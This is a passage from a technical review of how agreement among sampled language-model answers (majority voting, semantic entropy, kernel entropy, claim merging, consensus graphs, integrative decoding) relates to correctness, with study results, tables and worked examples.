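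The rule tested in practice drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it voted with 64 samples. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting with 64. Bahuguna could not identify why agreement failed here, but the rule's design probably contributed. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 would usually return the same answer. The rule also never returns one random sample, which would avoid the loss, so it could hardly have beaten voting even if agreement had been informative.

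The model's certainty about its final letter didn't help either. When a Qwen sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically still favored that sample's letter over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Within a problem, the model was no more certain of its letter in correct samples than in wrong ones. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

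### How well agreement predicts correctness

A larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. They drew 50 samples per question on GPQA and AIME. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These are the results on GPQA:

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Share of those cases that were wrong |
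|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most but were less accurate than mini's. When nearly every question has high agreement, agreement can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Agreement was most useful for mini, where it varied more.

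Part of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. In a test on 48 questions, shuffling the options cut mini's voting accuracy from 50% to 29%. Free-form answers have no option letters, so option position can't cause agreement among them.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* used the same data to examine why wrong samples agree. It estimated how often the model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Most wrong agreement can therefore be explained by the model's stable preference for a particular wrong answer, which would also appear in any new set of samples.

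Agreement can prove that an answer is right if we know how the wrong answers divide. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the wrong samples always split equally between two answers, neither can exceed half of all samples, so an answer with more than half must be correct. With three equal wrong answers, the threshold is a third. If there is only one wrong answer, even high agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the effective number of wrong answers had a median of only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. That implies a threshold of 67% to 75%, but errors on some questions are more concentrated than the median, so a wrong answer could still exceed it.

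Even when a model's sampled answers are all correct, changing the prompt can make it answer wrongly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents giving a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

### Confident errors in free-form answers

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats in free-form answers. They compared a model's answer at temperature zero with 15 random samples, using two-way entailment, and called an error self-consistent if all the answers matched. On trivia and science questions, self-consistent errors did not become much rarer as models grew larger, though other errors did.

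Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, near or below chance. This follows almost directly from the definition of entropy, because answers that all fall into one group have zero entropy, and no correct answer can score lower.

These errors overlapped less between models than the multiple-choice results might suggest. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Consistently making the same error is a stricter criterion than picking the same wrong option once, and free-form questions allow many more wrong answers.

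With free-form answers, the agreement itself may also not be real. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions when the grouping compared pairs of neighbouring words, and on 79% when it used embeddings. On some of the additional questions, the answers may agree in different words, while on others the embeddings may have merged answers that disagree. Only checking the groups could show how much of the apparent consensus on wrong answers comes from merge errors.

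### Where voting and disagreement help

Voting improves accuracy on many tests. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports a typical gain of 5% to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K, the multiple-choice science test ARC and the yes-or-no test StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result shows that voting can help even when there are only two possible answers. Whether it helps depends on whether the model usually prefers the right one.

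The gains from voting shrink as models improve, as *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also notes, but they can shrink without voting becoming less effective at correcting errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting over eight samples raised reasoning models' accuracy on familiar kinds of problems by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for other models. On unfamiliar kinds, where both had more room to improve, voting recovered 16% of the reasoning models' missing accuracy and 9% of the others'.

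Disagreement is also a useful warning. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They changed each question, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text, then scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1.

| Consistency | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 33.7% |

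Keeping only the consistent cases cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and discards about a tenth of the cases. But 60% of all the errors remain, because most cases are consistent. On the one benchmark with free-form numerical answers, 271 of the 327 errors (83%) were highly consistent. A person who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss most of the errors on that benchmark.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating predicted consensus as a sign that a question needs checking. But in the finance results, answers on which the samples disagreed were almost six times as likely to be wrong, which is a reason to check those first. Stopping once the samples agree can also save computation; in the GPT-4.1 study, it used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

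### What better grouping can repair

Better grouping can recover a correct answer when a program has split its votes among different wordings. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) proves this for a method that chooses the answer nearest the centre of the embeddings. Under its assumptions, if the majority of samples express the correct answer, the chance of choosing it approaches 100% as samples are added, even when no single wording of it has the most votes. If the majority share a wrong answer, the method chooses that answer, as voting does.

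On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the summary-token method missed the largest group on 7% of the questions. If correcting every miss turned a wrong answer into a right one, the truth score would rise from 43.5% to only 50.5%. On at least 49.5% of the questions, the method chose an answer from the largest group that did not match the reference. These figures assume that GPT-4.1's groups and strict grading are correct. Methods that miss the largest group more often, such as word overlap, could gain more from better grouping.

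Better grouping can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the lucky case with Canberra, joining the six Sydney answers makes the program return Sydney, and its confidence in that answer rises to 60%. Researchers who compare grouping rules should therefore count changes in both directions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does this for methods that replace the majority answer, calling a change from wrong to right a rescue and the reverse a regression. A new grouping rule with six rescues and four regressions per 100 questions would change ten verdicts but raise the truth score by only two points.

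Correcting a mistaken consensus requires information that the samples don't contain, such as a retrieved document, the result of running a program or a person's judgement. A second model can supply some of it. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. For self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.79, which rose to 0.87 when they added the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B as it read the same answers.

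## Can agreement be measured without sorting whole answers into groups?

Grouping puts every answer in exactly one group, even when the answer partly agrees with several others. Some methods avoid grouping by asking a language model to choose among the answers, using the similarity scores directly, or counting support for separate claims. All of them still need some way to decide what counts as the same, but the decision comes at a different point in each.

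### Letting a language model choose

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues proposed putting all the sampled answers in one prompt and asking the model that wrote them to select the most consistent one. The model can take partial agreement into account. In one of their examples, each answer is a list of names and no two lists are the same, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

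With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, the method nearly matched ordinary voting on mathematics. It also improved scores on summaries, which ordinary voting can't handle. These scores measure word overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | One random answer | Universal Self-Consistency | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| MATH | 28.0% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Summaries of government reports | 38.5 | 40.2 | Not applicable |
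| Summaries of television episodes | 30.2 | 31.7 | Not applicable |

When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the last two scores rose further, to 42.4 and 33.0. More detailed summaries seem to score higher on word overlap, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model found the summary with the most agreement.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 answers instead of eight, and the model's choices matched ordinary voting less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with long prompts and counted imperfectly.

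In June 2026, Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the method with up to 256 candidates. The table shows the share of Llama 8B's programs that passed their tests and the word-overlap scores for news summaries.

| Candidates | Programs, Llama 8B | Summaries, Llama 8B | Summaries, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random pick) | 66.0% | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 69.3% | 28.8 | 27.6 |
| 8 | 70.0% | 28.4 | 27.5 |
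| 16 | 69.7% | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 64 | 67.8% | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| 128 | 67.5% | 28.3 | 27.6 |
| 256 | Prompt too long | 28.6 | 27.7 |

On programs, the method beat embedding-based clustering with up to 16 candidates but trailed it with 64, where clustering reached 70.0%. Length was a tighter limit on MATH-500, where the responses include full solutions. Qwen 8B could compare eight responses, but 16 did not fit in the prompt.

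The result on summaries is stranger, because a model that ignored the content and always picked the first summary would score about 29.2 on average. Llama scored a full point less, so it must have systematically preferred summaries that shared fewer words with the reference. Chen and colleagues had found gains of about 1.5 points on summaries, but they used a different model and much longer source texts, and either could explain the difference.

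An answer's position in the prompt also affects whether a model chooses it. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, found that models tended to pick the first answer. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, noticed the same tendency when they gave ChatGPT as many of 50 sampled answers as would fit in the prompt. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that ask for lists, the answers it chose scored 14.9 out of 100, compared with 15.4 for a single direct answer.

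Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers mattered by shuffling them five times, and the scores hardly changed. But a model that always picked the first answer would also get about the same average score after every shuffle. Their gains over a random pick are better evidence that the model's choice depended on more than position.

The method doesn't report how many answers agree with the chosen one, so it gives no measure of confidence. It also leaves the model to interpret "most consistent". For the chameleon question, the model might choose the answer "communication", because it is the most common reason, or the answer with all three reasons, because it overlaps with every other answer. Without groups to inspect, a user can't tell which interpretation the model used.

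### Using similarity scores directly

Semantic entropy depends only on how the probability is divided among the groups, not on how similar the groups are. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models whose answers each form three groups, with the same probabilities for both models. One model's groups are unrelated and the other's are close in meaning, but both get the same semantic entropy.

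Nearest-neighbour entropy, the measure that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, is the simplest alternative to calculate. For *n* answers with pairwise similarities *f*(*i*, *j*), it is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f(i,j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large when answer *i* is similar to many others, and it includes the answer's similarity to itself, which is 1. A higher *U* means less agreement. The scale *τ* controls how quickly another answer's contribution shrinks as it becomes less similar to answer *i*.

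Suppose a model gives the answers "camouflage", "camouflage and communication", and "communication". The second answer has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, whose similarity to each other is 0.3. With *τ* = 1, *U* is −1.84. Three unrelated answers, with similarities of 0.1, would give −1.60, and three identical answers would give −2.10. The overlapping answers are therefore 49% of the way from no agreement to complete agreement.

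The next table compares them with a second set, in which two answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each.

| Answers | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 0.3 | *τ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three overlapping answers | 49% | 34% | 6% |
| Two identical answers and one outlier | 37% | 41% | 42% |

At *τ* = 1, the overlapping answers show more agreement, but at *τ* = 0.3 they show less. A small *τ* gives almost no credit for partial similarity, much like a strict cut-off. Choosing *τ* therefore still means deciding how much partial agreement should count.

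The result also depends on the rule used to compare answers. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with *τ* = 1 and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Under ROUGE-L, "The capital of France is Paris" would count as closer to "The capital of France is Madrid" than to "It's Paris".

Kernel Language Entropy uses an entailment classifier instead. It treats the answers as points in a network and adds up the strength of each link over both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. From these strengths it forms a matrix *L*, with the total strength of each answer's links on the diagonal and the negative of each link's strength elsewhere. It then calculates

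$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The *λ*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*, rescaled to add up to 1. Weaker links between the answers make these values more equal, which raises the entropy. The scale *t* controls how far similarity spreads through the network.

At *t* = 0.3, which Nikitin and colleagues consider a reasonable default, the entropy of two answers is 0.69 if they contradict each other, 0.65 if they are neutral and 0.54 if each entails the other. An omission can therefore fall between agreement and contradiction, which isn't possible when sorting answers into groups. But at *t* = 5, the entropy is almost zero for both neutral and equivalent pairs. Nikitin and colleagues warn about this and suggest plotting the entropy for networks with more and more links, to rule out values of *t* that are too large.

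They tested the measure on 60 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 2 70B, it detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy on all five question sets, by 0.05 to 0.14 in AUROC. With Falcon 40B, it was better on four and slightly worse on Natural Questions.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* later ranked 11 measures on one-sentence answers. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Kernel Language Entropy came between first and third, nearest-neighbour entropy sixth, and semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, between seventh and eleventh. Semantic entropy therefore did worse on these short answers than predictive entropy, which came third or fourth even though it treats every different wording as a separate answer.

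Graded measures may do better partly because they are less affected by a poor comparison rule. Kernel Language Entropy's lead over semantic entropy shrank in the tests that used Hoche and colleagues' trained encoder.

These entropies measure uncertainty but don't choose an answer. *Semantic Voting* (2025) scores each answer by the average similarity of its embedding to the others, and uses the scores as labels for further training. This worked as well as or better than having the model evaluate its own answers, with 0.1% to 5% of the computation. In the example above, "camouflage and communication" would score highest, at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. Choosing it is reasonable only if the two reasons are compatible.

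### Counting support for each claim

Longer answers contain many claims, and two biographies of the same person rarely agree on all of them. SelfCheckGPT therefore checks each sentence of one answer against several other sampled answers. This can identify sentences that have little support in the other samples, but it can't add facts that the checked answer left out.

Atomic Self-Consistency, the method that Thirukovalluru and colleagues introduced, builds a new answer from the best-supported parts of all the samples:

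1. The program splits 50 sampled answers into sentences, or into separate items if the answers are lists.
2. It groups sentences with similar embeddings, or items with similar spelling.
3. It discards groups with fewer members than a cut-off.
4. For ordinary text, it takes the longest sentence from each remaining group, and a language model combines them. For lists, it returns the first item from each group.

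A small example shows what this kind of method can gain and lose. Suppose a model writes three biographies of an invented scientist:

| | Biography 1 | Biography 2 | Biography 3 | Most support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1950 | 1950 | 1947 | 1950 (two) |
| Year of doctorate | 1975 | 1978 | 1975 | 1975 (two) |
| Age at doctorate | 25 | 28 | 28 | 28 (two) |
| Profession | Chemist | Biochemist | Biologist | Depends on the comparison rule |
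| A year working in Chile | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes (one) |

No two of the three biographies agree in full, so grouping whole answers would put each one in its own group. Counting how many biographies make each claim shows that two agree on a birth year, two on a doctorate year and two on an age.

But these three claims can't all be true, because someone born in 1950 couldn't have been 28 in 1975. Each biography is consistent on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the program combines the most popular version of each claim. A language model that edits the final text might detect the problem, but the votes don't show which claim to change.

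Matches between professions can also be intransitive. A loose comparison rule might match "chemist" with "biochemist" and "biochemist" with "biologist", but not "chemist" with "biologist". The program could then group either matching pair or all three. A strict rule would treat them as three different professions, and a cut-off of two would remove them all. That cut-off would also remove the year in Chile, even if it is true. Lowering the cut-off to one would keep that year, but it would also keep both birth years.

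### How well merging claims works

Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested their method with ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and on QAMPARI. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 29.3 | 15.4 |
| Sampled answer with the best-supported claims | 30.9 | 18.1 |
| Best-supported claims from all answers, merged | 32.2 | 19.5 |
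| Same number of randomly chosen groups, merged | 31.8 | 9.8 |

Merging beat choosing one answer on both ASQA and QAMPARI. But on ASQA, merging random groups achieved more than four fifths of the improvement over a direct answer, so most of the benefit came from including a wider range of sentences, and agreement added little. On QAMPARI, random groups halved the score, so counting support was needed to remove wrong items.

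The method also removed many correct answers. It found 20.5% of QAMPARI's reference answers, while a perfect selection from the same 50 samples would have found 40.1%. A lower cut-off keeps more correct answers but also keeps more wrong ones.

GPT-4 judged that, on average, 97.3% of the sentences in each group from ASQA had similar meanings. But Thirukovalluru and colleagues found some groups whose sentences differed in an important detail, such as the number of goals a footballer scored. The longest sentence represents the group, so a number that appears in only one answer could enter the final text as if the whole group supported it. The researchers also found sentences with the same meaning in separate groups.

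### Aligning the text of the answers

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, compare smaller pieces of text without first splitting the answers into claims. They adapted an algorithm that biologists use to align protein sequences. Their version lines up the words of several answers and finds the passages they all share. Where the answers differ between these passages, they use a language model to identify which versions mean the same thing.

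The result is a consensus graph, a network in which each response follows one path. The program keeps the pieces that appear in enough responses, and a language model corrects the grammar. With five responses, a piece must appear in at least two to meet a cut-off of 0.3, and in at least three to meet a cut-off of 0.5. If the remaining text is too fragmented, the model abstains.

This works best when the responses have a similar structure. Biographies shared about seven passages on average, each about eight words long, but in creative writing the shared passages were only about two words long. Order matters too, because the graph has no loops. If one biography mentions a prize before a marriage and another mentions the marriage first, the graph can match the prize or the marriage, but not both. The unmatched fact is then counted as having support from one fewer response, even if the wording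 is identical.

Ghosh and colleagues measured factual precision, the share of claims that a reference text supports. The precision of Qwen2.5-72B's biographies rose from 0.68 for an average response to 0.72 with a cut-off of 0.3. But they score an abstention as 1, so part of the improvement may come from writing fewer biographies. If the program abstained on ten of 100 people, and those ten biographies would have averaged 0.31, the mean would rise by about 0.07 without any change to the other 90.

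The abstentions were well chosen, though, since the responses that led the program to abstain had an average precision of 0.31, less than half the overall average. On questions with false assumptions, which a model should decline to answer, a cut-off of 0.5 reduced the share that Llama-3.3-70B answered from 62% to 27%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answered only 4% of these questions from a single response. But when asked for scientific references to support false claims, it answered 83% of the time, while the consensus graph reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 76% to 11%.

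### Building agreement in while writing

Integrative Decoding, the method from Cheng and colleagues, doesn't extract claims or compare finished answers. It first samples several responses. It then makes one prompt for each, containing the question, that response and the question again. The model processes all the prompts in parallel and writes a single new answer. For *N* responses *r*₁ to *r*_N to question *x*, it chooses each token by

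$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p(v \mid x, r_k, x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

Here *v* is a possible next token and *ŷ*₍<t₎ is the text written so far. The method appends the chosen token to every prompt, then repeats the process. It assumes that a model's output tends to agree with a response in its prompt, so each prompt makes words that fit its own response more likely, even if the wording is new.

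Adding log probabilities differs from giving each response one vote, because a token that one response makes very unlikely can lose even if most responses make it the most likely choice. Suppose two prompts each assign probability 0.6 to "July" as a birth month and 0.3 to "May", while a third assigns 0.05 to "July" and 0.9 to "May". Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so "July" gets 0.018 and "May" gets 0.081. "May" wins, although "July" is more likely under two of the three prompts.

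Cheng and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The following table shows the scores of three of them, first with greedy decoding and then with Integrative Decoding. The LongFact score combines the share of stated facts that are true with the number of true facts.

| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful answers | Biographies, correct claims | LongFact, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
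| Llama 2 | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 80.5 → 82.1 |
| Llama 3 | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 78.8 → 83.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 71.9 → 80.4 |

All six models improved on all three tests. The gain on LongFact, which asks for detailed descriptions often longer than a thousand tokens, came largely from including more true facts. For Gemma 2, the share of claims that were true rose only from 95.7% to 97.1%, but the measure of how many true facts it gave rose from 58.3 to 69.7. Using agreement therefore doesn't have to make answers shorter, although it does when a program only deletes claims with little support.

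On the same long descriptions, Universal Self-Consistency changed the combined score by between −2.9 and +1.7 points. But it chose from only four responses, because more would have exceeded many models' context limits, while Integrative Decoding used 16. On biographies, most of Llama 3's claims were still wrong after the improvement.

Integrative Decoding might avoid the contradiction in the invented biography. Once the new text says the scientist was born in 1950 and earned a doctorate in 1975, every prompt includes those dates, and the model may give the age at the doctorate as 25 even though two of the three biographies say 28. Cheng and colleagues checked coherence using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and found no clear difference from greedy decoding. However, they used TruthfulQA's short answers, which leave little room for contradictions between distant claims.

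### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Work after sampling | Best suited to | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Self-Consistency | One call that reads all the answers | A few answers that fit easily in one prompt | One sampled answer |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Up to 90 classifier runs for ten answers | Deciding whether to trust a short answer | An uncertainty score |
| *Semantic Voting* | One embedding per answer | Ranking many answers cheaply | A score for each answer |
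| Atomic Self-Consistency | Sentence embeddings and one call, or spelling comparisons for lists | Lists and questions with several correct parts | A new answer |
| Consensus graph | Comparisons where the texts differ, then one call | Factual texts with a similar structure | A new answer or an abstention |
| Integrative Decoding | One more answer, written with a parallel prompt for each sample | Long factual texts, if token probabilities are available | A new answer |

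Counting claims doesn't have to take much computation. In Cheng and colleagues' timing test with four samples, Universal Self-Consistency took 9 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long. Two methods that used repeated prompts to check individual facts took 71 and 82 times as long. Ghosh and colleagues compared their graph with another method that uses a language model to split answers into claims. On 25 biographies, the graph needed about 13,400 tokens from the second model per person, while the other method needed 76,200, and the graph's factual precision was slightly higher.

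Merging parts of different answers is riskier when the parts depend on each other. For mathematics, Ghosh and colleagues therefore keep each solution whole and use the graph to find where the solutions diverge. The model then checks its work at those points and discards any solution where it finds an error. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised accuracy on MATH from 59% with ordinary voting to 65%. Merging the popular pieces gave 61%, so it still improved on voting despite the risk.

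The reasons in the chameleon answers are compatible, so merging them is safer. Of the nine answers, five mention communication, four mention camouflage and four mention temperature. A program that keeps claims found in at least four answers returns all three reasons. If the minimum is five, it returns only communication.
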